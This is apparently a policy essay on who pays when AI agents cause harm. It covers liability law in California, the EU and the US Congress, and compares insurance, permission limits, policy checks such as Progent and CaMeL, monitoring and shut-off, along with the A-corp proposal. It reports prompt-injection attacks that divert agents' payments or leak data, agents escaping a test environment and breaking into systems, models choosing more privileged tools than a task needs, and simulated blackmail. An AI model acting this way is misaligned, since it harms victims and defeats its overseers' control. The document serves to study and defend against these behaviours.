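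California's AB 316 removes the defence that Air Canada attempted. The California Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no defendant who had succeeded with that defence, so the law mostly prevents a future loophole. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which supported the bill, accepted that it would not make a claimant's case easier to prove.

Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, feared that the wording would also stop defendants from presenting relevant evidence about an AI system. The final text, in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, allows evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". The bookkeeping firm could not tell a California court that its agent had acted on its own, but it could still argue that nobody could have foreseen the forgery,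 or that the developer was more to blame.

### Europe's strict liability for software

The Product Liability Directive changes more, because it does not require the claimant to show that anyone was careless. The claimant must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage. "Product" now includes software, and a product is defective if it lacks the safety a person is entitled to expect. In deciding this, a court must consider the product's ability to keep learning after release.

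The main defendant is the manufacturer, which for an agent usually means the developer. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also claim from the importer or from the manufacturer's authorised representative. A company that only runs the agent is not liable under these rules unless it has substantially modified the agent. The European Commission withdrew its proposal for a separate AI Liability Directive in 2025. According to *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (Micallef Grimaud, 2026), that leaves operators' liability largely to national law.

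Several provisions raise the chance that a claimant wins:

- A claimant with a plausible case can have the court order the developer to disclose evidence. If the developer fails to, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant who shows that a defect or a causal link is likely can have the court presume it. The developer may then try to rebut the presumption.
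- A third party's contribution to the damage does not reduce the developer's liability. Where a defect let an attacker hijack an agent through text on a web page, the developer could not subtract the attacker's share.
- A developer that still controls the software cannot escape by showing that an update introduced the defect later, or that the defect came from a missing safety update.

The directive's scope is narrow. It covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of data, but not property or data used only for professional purposes. Only natural persons can claim, and Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) adds that the directive excludes purely financial loss and most software that businesses sell to each other. A household could claim if its personal agent deleted its photo archive, but the hotel with 40 empty rooms and the bookkeeping firm's corporate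 clients could not. Moffatt, although a consumer, would have had no claim for an overpriced ticket because that loss is purely financial.

The new rules apply to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The original text set the date as "after 9 December", but a correction published in May 2026 changed it so that a product first sold on the 9th is covered. An agent placed on the market before the 9th stays under the 1985 directive. Member states also have until 9 December to pass their own laws, and an EU directive generally creates duties for private companies only through such laws.

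Many states left this late. In September 2026, Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026), product liability lawyers at Reed Smith, counted three countries that had finished, Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania, and twelve with draft laws. Seven more had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Germany published its act on 27 October, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). Ireland had not published a draft by 4 December, when the law firm Matheson wrote *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), but the responsible department said it would meet the deadline.

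National laws will differ in ways that matter for agents. Finland and Sweden propose to drop the word "excessive" from the rule on difficulties of proof, which arguably makes the presumption easier to obtain. Lanphear and colleagues question whether the directive permits this. German courts will be able to order third parties, including software and service providers, to disclose evidence. That could help a victim whose agent passed its work through several companies, but a third party's refusal to disclose doesn't create a presumption that the product was defective.

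The United Kingdom is moving in the same direction more slowly. On 8 October 2026, its Law Commission opened a consultation on treating software and AI systems as products, and it expects to report in late 2027.

### The American hacking bill

The break-ins by agents in 2026 exposed a different gap in the United States. The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, is aimed at people who knowingly or intentionally break into computers. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) asked in *AI Gone Rogue* whether a company could be liable under the Act when an agent broke in without direct human instruction.

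Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy responded with the AI Agent Accountability Act. According to MeriTalk, the bill would make operators liable if they knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. Developers would be criminally and civilly liable if they knew or had reason to know of the agent's hacking abilities and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could also sue to block such conduct.

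The operator's test leaves it unclear whose recklessness counts. Recklessness ordinarily means that a person knew of a risk and took it anyway, and it's hard to see how a court could find that in software. In his newspaper article previewing the bill, Hawley wrote of users who "deploy the agents in a reckless way", which courts know how to assess. The developer's test looks easier to meet. After the publicity that followed the Hugging Face break-in, the developer of a leading model could hardly claim that it had no reason to know what its agents could do.

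Criminal liability also changes the deterrence condition, because a defendant's assets don't limit a prison sentence. Murphy said that the bill would force the heads of large AI companies to develop responsibly or face prison. However, the bill deals only with hacking, so the false bookings and the forged invoices would remain matters for ordinary civil law.

The bill's future is uncertain. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported its introduction on 1 October, the day after a Senate hearing on rogue agents. The hearing ended without agreement on next steps, and Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes Hawley as at odds with much of his party and the White House. On 9 November, lawyers at Dickinson Wright were still writing about what would happen if the bill passed.

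### Contracts that move the bill

Legislation determines who is liable to the victim, but a contract between developer and operator can determine who ultimately pays. Dickinson Wright warns that the bill and the industry's contracts are moving in opposite directions. The updated terms of one of the largest developers make customers "solely responsible".

Suppose the bookkeeping firm accepted terms like these, its agent then sent $2 million to the fraudsters, and the clients sued the firm. If the terms are enforceable, the firm cannot recover anything from the developer, even if the model was unusually easy to fool. The clients never agreed to the terms, so they can still sue the developer directly, but many courts limit negligence claims for purely financial loss.

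Some contracts also include an indemnity, a promise by the customer to reimburse the developer for such claims. It's worth only as much as the customer can pay. If the clients won the full $2 million from the developer and the firm had $500,000, the developer would bear at least $1.5 million of the loss, and so would still have a financial reason to improve the model.

Shifting the loss to the operator can make sense when the operator is better placed to prevent it. For example, only the bookkeeping firm can require a person to approve large payments. But a term that makes the operator pay for every failure weakens the developer's incentive to train the model to resist forged documents, which only the developer can do. A bank may be able to negotiate a different split, but a small firm will usually have to accept the standard terms or go elsewhere.

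The EU directive prevents a developer from using a contract to limit its liability to the injured person. As Legal 500 explains, developers can therefore no longer control this risk through their terms of service. But the directive mostly does not cover losses between businesses, which are the losses that supplier contracts mainly allocate.

### Operators who cannot pay

The small bookkeeping firm is judgment-proof for most of the loss it might cause. It can't pay more than $500,000, so making the law stricter doesn't help. Supporters of liability reply that someone with more money, usually an insurer, can be made to cover what the firm can't pay.

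Insurance could change the firm's decision, but probably not if it is voluntary. The table uses the earlier numbers, with an 80% chance of being held liable. It assumes that the insurer charges exactly the expected cost of claims and lowers the premium for firms that employ a reviewer.

| Expected yearly cost to the small firm | Without the reviewer | With the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Uninsured, with $500,000 to lose | $20,000 | $44,000 |
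| Insured for the full $2 million | $80,000 | $56,000 |

If insurance is optional, the firm buys none and doesn't hire the reviewer, because that is cheapest. If the law requires insurance, the firm hires the reviewer because this lowers its total cost from $80,000 to $56,000. The registry also becomes useful again, because at a 40% chance of liability the insured firm would pay $40,000 without the reviewer and $48,000 with one, so it would not hire. The firm therefore hires the reviewer only when compulsory insurance is combined with better tracing.

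This works only if insurers can tell careful firms from careless ones. If they can't, every firm pays the same premium and none gains by hiring a reviewer. Insurers also struggle to price a risk with little claims history. Thousands of firms may run agents on the same model, and a single flaw could bring all their claims in the same week. Insurers may respond by excluding AI losses. In Germany, the trade press article *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (AssCompact, 2026) warned insurance brokers that the new product liability law could leave businesses with gaps in their cover, and urged them to check existing policies before a claim arose.

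With a bond, the operator sets money aside, or pays a guarantor to promise it, before the agent may run. At an 80% chance of liability, the firm needs at least $1.25 million at stake before the reviewer is worth $40,000 to it. A firm worth $500,000 cannot deposit that much, and a guarantor would charge heavily or refuse. This may be right for a dangerous agent, but for an ordinary one it would favour large companies for no good reason.

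The remaining option is to make the developer liable. Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin have proposed this in a separate bill, the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products and let people bring product liability claims against the companies responsible, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Senator Hawley's office. Developers tend to have more money than their customers, and they can spread the cost of a precaution across them. If a developer spent $2 million a year on detecting forged invoices and 1,000 firms used the result, the cost would be $2,000 per firm, compared with $40,000 for each firm to have its own reviewer.

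Developer liability also has gaps. A developer may not know what access each customer gives the agent. Some models come from volunteers or from companies that no longer exist, and the EU directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. A compensation scheme of the kind the directive permits would pay some victims in these cases, but it would give operators no reason to take care unless their contributions depended on how careful they were.

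### Agents that nobody can foresee or control

Liability may seem pointless, and perhaps unfair, if the person who pays could not have prevented the harm. At the Senate hearing, Chris Painter, president of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, said that agents now do so much, so quickly, that people often cannot supervise them in detail. Krishnan (2026) reported in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* that companies use AI systems to watch other AI systems instead.

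Supporters of legal responsibility reply that an operator can control the risk without controlling each action. The operator decides whether to use an agent, which model to choose and what access to grant. Similarly, the keeper of a dangerous animal can't direct its movements, but can build a fence or decide not to keep it.

How well this reply works depends on the standard of liability. Suppose the bookkeeping firm has ample assets, its agent saves it $70,000 a year, and no available precaution reduces the 5% annual chance of losing $2 million. The expected harm is $100,000 a year, so it would be better if the firm did not use the agent. Under strict liability, with an 80% chance of having to pay for a loss, the firm expects to pay $80,000 a year, which is more than it saves, so it stops using the agent. Under a negligence rule, it can argue that it took all reasonable care because no useful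 precaution existed, so it continues. Strict liability can therefore reduce harm that nobody knows how to prevent, although it may also discourage the use of agents that mainly benefit people other than the operator.

Existing law only partly takes this approach. AB 316 lets the defendant argue that the harm was unforeseeable. The EU directive is strict in principle, but it includes a "development risk" defence for a manufacturer who proves that scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. Lanphear and colleagues report that most of the draft national laws keep this defence, though Finland will continue to exclude it. The defence could matter a great deal for AI agents, because developers often can't explain why a model did something.

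Failures become more foreseeable as incidents accumulate. The first company whose agent broke out of a test environment could perhaps say that nobody expected it, but a company whose agent does the same a year later, after published investigations and a Senate hearing, will find that harder to say. Each public report of an incident weakens the next defendant's excuse, which strengthens liability without any change in the law. This doesn't help the victims of a new kind of failure.

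Another response is to tell companies in advance how much care is enough. A California bill pending in 2025, SB 813, would have given an AI model's developer a rebuttable presumption against liability if a private body designated by the state's attorney general had certified the model. Developers would get more certainty, but deterrence would depend on how strict the certifier was. TRUSTe's record is discouraging, because the websites that carried its privacy seal were less trustworthy than those that didn't.

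### Losses that no defendant could cover

No company could pay full damages for the largest harms. If a developer with $100 billion in assets faces a 1-in-1,000 chance each year that its agent causes a $1 trillion disaster, a precaution that cuts the chance to 1 in 10,000 is worth $900 million a year to society. It is worth at most $90 million a year to the developer, even if the developer is certain to be traced and held liable, because it can't lose more than its assets. Better tracing can't close this gap. Insurance for $1 trillion doesn't exist, and making the developer liable adds nothing when it is already the defendant.

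Money is also a poor substitute for some losses, whatever their size. Hawley's own example was an agent that crashes a hospital's emergency room. If a patient dies, a court can award damages to the family, and the prospect of paying them may make the hospital's supplier more careful, but the money does not compensate the patient.

Supporters of legal responsibility can accept prior limits for such cases without giving up their position elsewhere. He and colleagues already treat prevention as complementary to attribution. A more determined supporter might rely on criminal penalties, which apply even to defendants who cannot pay damages. But a prison sentence has a maximum length, and it deters only people who think the disaster might happen and that they would survive to stand trial.

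## The case for relying on permissions, containment and monitoring

A technical limit doesn't depend on the operator expecting to be found or having something to lose. The small bookkeeping firm had so few assets that a reviewer wasn't worth paying for. But if its bank refuses to send more than $50,000 a day without a second person's approval, the clients can lose at most $50,000 to the forged invoices on the first day.

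Agents also act faster than courts. Jake Moffatt's small claim took 15 months, while an agent with a bank connection could send thousands of payments in an afternoon. Some of the harm may be permanent, because a bank can sometimes recall a transfer but usually not after a fraudster has withdrawn the money.

Technical limits work even when the courts can't reach the wrongdoer. If a fraudster abroad hijacks an honest firm's agent to steal money, the victim may be able to sue the firm, but the fraudster keeps the money. A limit that blocks the payment prevents the loss. Supporters of technical limits would therefore spend on them first, because preventing a loss avoids the need to trace the culprit, sue or compensate the victim.

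### Paying a supplier

Suppose a furniture maker owes its timber supplier $18,400 and tells its agent to pay the October invoice. The agent has to find the invoice in the company mailbox, look up the supplier's bank account in the accounting system and send one payment. A fraudster posing as the supplier has also emailed the company a new account number. The agent's language model receives both messages as text and may act on either.

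Least privilege means giving the agent only the access its task requires. Here it needs to read the supplier's mail, read the supplier's entry in the accounting system and make a payment. It doesn't need to change the entry or see the payroll. Without permission to change the entry, it can't replace the stored account number with the fraudster's. But an agent with general access to the payment system can still pay the wrong account.

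It can be hard to know in advance what access a task needs. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to do whatever a colleague's email requests. At first the agent needs only to find that email. In it, the colleague asks for a summary of recent messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, so the agent then needs access to more mail and to Slack.

Permissions that look reasonable for each agent separately can also be risky in combination, a problem that *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) examines. If one of the furniture maker's agents can edit the supplier list and another can pay any supplier on it, a fraudster who misleads the first can get paid by the second.

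A narrow, expiring credential puts the limits into the token the agent presents to the bank. The token might allow one payment of up to $18,400, only to the supplier's account, before six o'clock on Friday. A thief who copied it could do little more than pay the supplier early, whereas a thief with the company's banking password could empty its account. But the bank has to support such limits, and it cannot tell from the token whether the timber arrived.

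To contain the agent, the furniture maker could run it on a machine that connects only to the mail server, the accounting system and the bank. A hijacked agent then couldn't upload the customer list to a stranger's website, although it might still email the list to someone. Containment also wouldn't stop the agent from paying the fraudster instead of the supplier, since both payments go through the bank. And capable agents have escaped from environments that their developers intended to be closed, including in the Hugging Face breach.

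### A check outside the model

A policy check examines each action before it happens. To act on another system, an agent's model produces a tool call, a structured request that consists of a tool's name and some arguments, such as an account number and an amount. In Progent, the system that Shi and colleagues built, a separate program compares every call with a list of rules. It blocks any call that no rule allows and returns an error message, so that the agent can continue with the rest of its task. The furniture maker's rule might be:

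allow pay(*account*, *amount*) if *account* = the supplier's stored account and *amount* ≤ $18,400

The fraudster's account number doesn't match, so the payment fails. The program compares account numbers and never processes the fraudster's message, so the message's wording can't affect the result.

Under this rule, the agent could still pay the same invoice twice. *Sapien* (2026) describes a "stateful" policy engine, which can take earlier actions into account and refuse the second payment. More generally, *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) notes that what a check can enforce depends on the information it has at that moment. For example, a check that receives only an account number and an amount can't detect that half the timber is missing.

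Writing such rules by hand for every request would take longer than paying the invoice. In Progent, a language model writes the first policy from the user's request, before the agent has read any outside text. The model can propose changes as the agent learns more. A solver, which is a program that settles logical questions exactly, then compares the old policy *P* with the proposed policy *P*′. If *A*(*P*) is the set of tool calls that *P* allows, the change takes effect automatically only if

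*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

This means the new policy allows nothing that the old one blocked. Any other change needs approval. The furniture maker's first policy might allow a payment to any stored supplier account, then narrow to one account once the agent has looked it up. Adding the fraudster's account would widen the policy, so it would need approval even if the message had fooled the model into proposing it.

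CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues designed in 2025, separates planning from reading. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains that one language model sees only the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes a short program to carry out the task. A second model processes the mail but cannot use tools. The fraudster's message therefore can't add a step to the program, such as forwarding the whole mailbox.

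The message could still change a value that the program uses. If the program takes the account number from the latest email, it will follow its plan and still pay the fraudster. CaMeL therefore also tracks where each value came from, and the operator can require that account numbers come from the accounting system. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) gives an altered recipient address as an example of what such a rule blocks.

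### Approval, monitoring and shut-off

The furniture maker may want a person to approve any payment above $10,000 or to a new account. That person can ring the supplier on a number from an old contract and ask whether it has changed banks. But a reviewer who sees only an amount and a company name may miss the changed account number. Reviewers also get tired. Checking 200 requests at 30 seconds each takes 100 minutes, and the last ones probably get less thought than the first.

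An attacker can make this worse by triggering a flood of approval requests. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) proposes a fixed budget of requests to prevent it. The paper also hypothesises that human approval helps only when it follows an automatic check. This seems plausible because the check would leave the reviewer with fewer, harder cases.

Live monitoring can find patterns that a check on one call misses. Three payments of $9,900 to the same supplier in one day would each avoid the approval rule but look suspicious together. The monitor needs a record of all three, and it may react too late. If the bank sends money instantly, an alarm ten seconds afterwards can stop only later payments, so the bank or the company may need to delay unusual ones.

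Shutting the agent off is the last resort, and it depends on a person or monitoring program noticing the problem first. The operator can stop the agent or withdraw its credentials, and a developer that hosts the model can cut off one customer or all of them. Neither can recall a payment that has already been sent. A badly timed shut-off can also cause a loss. If the agent stops after the bank has sent the money but before the accounts show it, whoever takes over may pay the invoice again.

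### What the tests found

Most tests of these systems use prompt injection. AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark, has 97 user tasks that involve simulated office software, banking, Slack and travel booking. Researchers combine the tasks with attackers' goals to produce 949 attack cases. They measure how often attacks succeed and how many user tasks the agent completes.

One reason to put the check outside the model is that models can be poor at managing their own access. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) reports 500 carefully crafted attacks on each of four models in each of two settings. On average, 90.55% of attacks succeeded against agents that decided one step at a time, and 79.05% against agents that planned first. The more capable models tended to do worse, because they were better at following complex instructions, including the attacker's.

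Outside checks reduced attack success to a few per cent or less. The CaMeL figures in the table are averages over five models. The attacks were tested on MultiAgentDojo and the useful tasks on AssetOpsBench, both of which are benchmarks for groups of agents.

| System | Successful attacks, without and with it | Useful tasks completed, without and with it |
|---|---|---|
| Progent on AgentDojo | 39.9% and 1.0% | 79.4% and 76.3% with no attack; 54.0% and 61.3% under attack |
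| Progent on ASB, another benchmark | 70.3% and 3.9% | About the same |
| CaMeL on each agent separately | 12.9% and 0.2% | 21.6 percentage points fewer with it |
| CaMeL extended across agents | 12.9% and 0.0% | About 25 percentage points fewer with it |

When nobody was attacking, agents on AgentDojo completed only about three fewer tasks per hundred with Progent than without it. Under attack, they completed more tasks with Progent, presumably because attacks diverted them less often.

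Shi and colleagues ran these tests with GPT-4o, now an old model, and had the system accept every request to widen a policy, as a careless user might. When a person reviewed the first policy and each request, no attack on AgentDojo succeeded. Only 6% of policy updates needed such a review. Most of the remaining failures on ASB involved harmful tools with names and descriptions very similar to those of legitimate ones. Shi and colleagues think even people would struggle to tell them apart without knowing beforehand which tools to trust.

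CaMeL reduces task completion more because the planning model has to write its program before it receives the tools' results. The two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, had a smaller drop than average. They completed 13.4 percentage points fewer tasks with CaMeL on each agent, and extending it across agents lowered completion by less than one further point. A business might accept that loss for payments but not for summarising meeting notes.

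The extension matters because protecting each agent doesn't automatically protect a group of agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked three agents, each running CaMeL, to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague. One agent's instructions to the next included database text containing an attacker's request, and the second agent emailed the applicants' details to an outside address. The extended version keeps such text separate from instructions when it passes between agents. But the researchers ran CaMeL without rules about where data may go, so their results don't cover attacks such as the altered account number.

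Attack success also depends heavily on the attacks and the model. None of the MultiAgentDojo attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5, even without CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating this as general resistance, since stronger attacks have succeeded against every leading model in large tests. *Sapien* similarly criticises the usual tests for not separating the strength of the policy from the model's own resistance. It proposes checking whether the policy itself would permit an attack, and having another agent search for a harmful sequence of actions that the rules allow.

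Even a low success rate may be too high if the attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 100 independent attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). A fixed rule always produces the same result for the same call, so repeated attempts help only if the attacker finds a gap in the rules. This is a strong argument for fixed rules over training a model to be suspicious, provided the rules are right.

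### The two bills in Congress

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026. They cited the Hugging Face breach, although the posted draft dates from 13 July, before Hugging Face disclosed the breach (Virtualization Review, 2026). In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), published by Lieu's office, they argue that no current rule requires developers of powerful models to keep a working way to intervene.

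The July draft of the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, if the company offers them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. The Department of Homeland Security would require these companies to be able to stop the model, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. It would also consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the system, disabling one capability or moving work that depends on it to a backup.

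After a "covered incident", the department could order a company to use these powers. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force during the review. Ignoring the order could cost up to $20 million a day. Covered incidents include unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage, and interference with a lawful shut-down instruction. The furniture maker's $18,400 loss would be far below the damage threshold.

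The draft bill excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the Hugging Face breach began during a test of an unreleased OpenAI model. The bill might therefore not have applied to the incident its sponsors cite. The draft defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", so the government could argue that the exclusion ended once the agents escaped. But the draft doesn't define "other structured testing", and a company would probably rely on that phrase.

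A developer's shut-off also can't stop copies of a model that other people run on their own computers. Under the draft, the department must consider how a company releases its models when deciding which systems to cover, but the company still couldn't recall a model it had published.

On 26 November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. If Congress doesn't, its supporters will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), sees support for mandatory kill switches in both parties but considers the timing of any law uncertain under divided government.

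The other bill deals with agents inside ordinary organisations. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act on 9 September, according to *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), from Gottheimer's office. It would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write standards for keeping an inventory of agents, verifying who built and runs each one, monitoring them and withdrawing their access. The inventory may be the most useful part, because a company can't restrict an agent it doesn't know about. An employee of the furniture maker, for example, could connect an agent to the company's bank account without telling anyone.

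Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* adds that the standards would cover tamper-proof logs of agents' actions. NIST would have a year after enactment to write the standards, which would be voluntary for most organisations, though the bill would press federal contractors to comply. It is unclear whether any committee has taken the bill up.

### Permitted payments that do harm

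An action can satisfy every rule and still be harmful. Suppose a dishonest employee at the timber supplier sends an invoice for wood that nobody ordered. The account is correct and the amount is below the cap, so the agent pays it. The furniture maker can respond with a stricter rule that lets the agent pay an invoice only if it matches both a purchase order and a delivery note.

This works because both documents are in the company's records. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) finds that such checks help only where software can decide from the state of the system whether an action breaks the policy. In those cases, the checks can also improve the agent's work, because if a forbidden change to a record goes through, the agent gets no warning and carries on as though the task had succeeded.

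Many legal duties fall outside that range. If the furniture maker is close to insolvency, courts in many countries may later reverse a payment that favoured one creditor over the others. Accountants could need months to establish whether the company was already insolvent on Friday, so a payment rule can't determine that in a fraction of a second.

Supporters of technical limits reply that a rule doesn't have to settle every case. The agent can pay routine invoices and pass unusual ones to a person. A daily spending cap limits the loss from problems nobody foresaw, even when their cause is unknown. This is a good answer for payments, where the loss can be measured in money. It is weaker for duties such as fairness to job applicants, because capping the number of applicants an agent may reject doesn't make the rejections lawful.

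### Excess access and false alarms

Narrow permissions take effort to maintain. If every invoice requires a new credential, a busy manager will eventually give the agent the main banking password. The agent may then use the extra access. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) reports that most of the eleven models it tested sometimes chose a more powerful tool than the task required, and did so considerably more often after a weaker tool had failed.

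Automation is the best reply to this objection. On AgentDojo, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 2.5% using only the initial policy that a language model wrote from the user's request, so nobody had to write rules for each task. A bank could also refuse to accept its customers' main passwords from agents, so that giving an agent broad access would no longer be the easier option.

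Monitoring can miss attacks and raise false alarms. Shi and colleagues found high rates of both when three prompt-injection detectors were tested on AgentDojo. Even a much better monitor would produce mostly false alarms if attacks were rare. Suppose 10 of a company's 10,000 monthly payments are fraudulent, and its monitor catches 9 of them but also flags 2% of legitimate payments. Staff would receive about 209 alarms a month, of which about 200 would be false.

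A company that shut the agent down at every alarm would struggle to pay its suppliers. Holding a flagged payment until someone has checked it disrupts much less, so an imperfect monitor can still be worth having. This works better for payments, which can usually wait an hour, than for actions that are useful only if taken immediately.

Several imperfect controls can also stop more attacks together than any one of them would alone. If three controls each miss 10% of attacks and fail independently, only one attack in 1,000 gets past all three. But if the agent, the monitor and the program that writes the policy all use the same model, one deceptive message might mislead all of them, and the combined failure rate could be close to 10%. A fixed check on account numbers helps here partly because it fails for different reasons than a language model does.

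### Limits that protect the operator first

The furniture maker will naturally write rules that protect its own money. The $18,400 cap doesn't help a customer whose home address the agent discloses. Some limits could harm other people. For example, a rule that delays every payment for 60 days gives the company plenty of time to detect fraud, but it makes suppliers wait for money they need.

If operators alone decide which limits to install, the technical approach depends on the same incentives as liability and has the same problem with operators who cannot pay damages.

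Other parties can also impose limits. Progent can rank policies from several parties so that a lower-ranked policy can't allow an action that a higher-ranked one forbids. A bank's fraud rules could rank above the furniture maker's policy, for example. But the bank has little reason to protect the addresses of the furniture maker's customers, and those customers have no access to the agent's settings.

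A legislature could require limits on their behalf, but neither bill in Congress would do much to limit an ordinary business agent. The AI Kill Switch Act covers only the largest systems, and most organisations could ignore the standards under the Stop Rogue AI Act.

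## The case for making the agent itself answerable in law

Liability for operators and limits on software both depend on a human to choose the precautions. Arbel and colleagues argue that this won't be enough once agents make many decisions that no human sees. They want the law to act on the agent as well, by putting something it needs at risk.

Their opening example is set in 2030. A householder lets an AI assistant improve a slow internet connection. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model, and works with cheap open-source agents that probe nearby access points. Those agents consult an outside network-mapping service. Three months later, the FBI explains that the home network has been using a defence contractor's network without authorisation. By then the open-source agents no longer exist, the mapping service claims it only relayed its users' data, and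 nobody admits to running the agent that approved the connection.

### Thin and thick identity

To hold a human responsible for an agent's action, a court must know who was behind the agent. Arbel and colleagues call this link between an action and a human "thin identity" and compare it to the checks banks make on their customers. Registries and signed credentials are meant to provide this link.

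"Thick identity" means identifying the agent itself as a lasting unit with stable, coherent goals. The unit may be one running copy of a model or a large group of copies. Here, having a goal means only that the system behaves in ways that tend to bring about some result, and the agent doesn't have to be conscious.

They use Walmart to explain why thin identity is not enough. Suppose an employee commits a murder and the law can punish only the company. Walmart can sometimes prevent such crimes by choosing and supervising its staff well, but the employee knows the plan and can prevent the murder simply by not committing it. This is why the law also threatens the employee with punishment. Someone who uses an AI agent is often in Walmart's position. They can choose and instruct the agent carefully and still not know how it will do the task, and checking every decision would cost more than the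 agent saves.

The comparison assumes that agents have goals of their own. In support, Arbel and colleagues point out that a model generalises from its training in ways nobody fully controls, and that its instructions and surroundings then influence it further. They cite simulations in which models with conflicting goals attempted blackmail. This is good evidence that agents sometimes do things nobody asked for, but weaker evidence that an agent keeps the same goals from one task to the next. Researchers can test separately whether agents change their behaviour when threatened with a penalty.

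A penalty also has to reach the right agent. The article gives the example of identical twins, Anna and Betty, who are so alike that Anna gets the blame for whatever either does. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, she has no reason to behave, so the law must treat them as two agents. If both twins are happy as long as one of them gets what she wants, punishing only one deters neither, so the law must treat them as one agent.

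With software, it's hard to know which case applies. Copies of the same model may share one goal or compete with each other, and models from different companies may work as a team. A developer can also replace an agent's model, instructions and memory one at a time until nothing of the original remains.

### How an A-corp would work

Arbel and colleagues don't try to work out from outside which agents share a goal. They propose an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, and expect the agents to sort themselves. For the home network, it would work like this:

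1. The householder forms an A-corp and discloses that they own it. A later sale takes effect only once the register records it.
2. The A-corp holds money in its own name. It can make contracts, sue and be sued.
3. The householder gives a private key to a managing agent. Whatever an agent does with the A-corp's digital certificate is the A-corp's act in law. Without the certificate, the A-corp has legally done nothing.
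4. The manager issues limited tokens to other agents. One copy may inspect the network settings but not change them, and another may spend up to $100. The manager can withdraw these tokens.
5. A bank or shop checks the token before acting on it. If the action causes harm, the victim can sue the A-corp, and a court can take its assets.

An ordinary employer can sometimes avoid liability by showing that an employee acted outside the job. An A-corp could not use this defence for one of its agents, because the agent would have no separate legal identity. The A-corp would pay for anything done with its certificate, which would give its manager a financial reason to issue tokens with narrow permissions.

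Like other registration schemes, the certificate rule has a gap where an agent can act without identifying itself, as in the case that opens the article. An agent that logs into a router with a factory-set password doesn't have to show a certificate, so the A-corp could deny the act was its own. The rule works much better for payments and contracts, where the other side can insist on a certificate, than for break-ins.

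### From scarce resources to lawful conduct

The more ambitious claim is that A-corps would come to act as single agents with stable goals and would respond to liability. Most of the argument's five steps rest on assumptions.

- Agents pursue goals, and goals take resources, above all computing power, without which an agent can't run. This "resource constraint thesis" is the most secure step. But an agent with a short task may not need the A-corp's money once the task is done.
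- Agents hold those resources through A-corps. This assumes that the law and the market leave them few other routes. An agent that can run on stolen computers could lose the A-corp's money and carry on.
- A manager gives broad control only to agents that share its goals, because it has no legal remedy if another keyholder spends the money on something else. This assumes that it can judge other agents' goals and its own. Arbel and colleagues cite research on whether models can report their internal states, but accept that managers will make mistakes.
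- A-corps that share control badly run out of money and disappear, so the survivors are those with coherent goals. This assumes enough competition, and failures that do limited damage on the way.
- The survivors avoid harming people because paying damages would leave them with less for their goals. This assumes that victims usually discover the harm and win more than the A-corp gained from it.

The other steps don't give the last one enough support. Competition favours A-corps that keep their money, and these may not be the ones that obey the law. Suppose an A-corp can earn $10,000 by secretly copying a rival's customer list, with a 5% chance of having to pay $100,000. The expected penalty is $5,000, so an A-corp that calculates well will copy the list and grow faster than one that doesn't copy it. Likely penalties deter a coherent agent more easily, but such an agent is also better at noticing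 when it will probably escape them.

Arbel and colleagues also point out in a footnote that if the managing agent's goals differ from the owner's, the owner can withdraw the A-corp's money as dividends and close it. The agent would have less reason to protect the money because it could not count on using it for its own goals. They suggest that an owner might pay a successful manager a kind of salary by letting it spend some of the assets on its own aims. Some owners might agree, but many would probably replace the agent with a more obedient one.

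If the agent shares the owner's goals, it already has a reason to avoid losing the owner's money, and ordinary liability for the owner would have much the same effect as the A-corp. The A-corp therefore adds most when the agent's goals differ from its owner's, but that is also when the agent's control over the assets is weakest.

### Why registration would be compulsory

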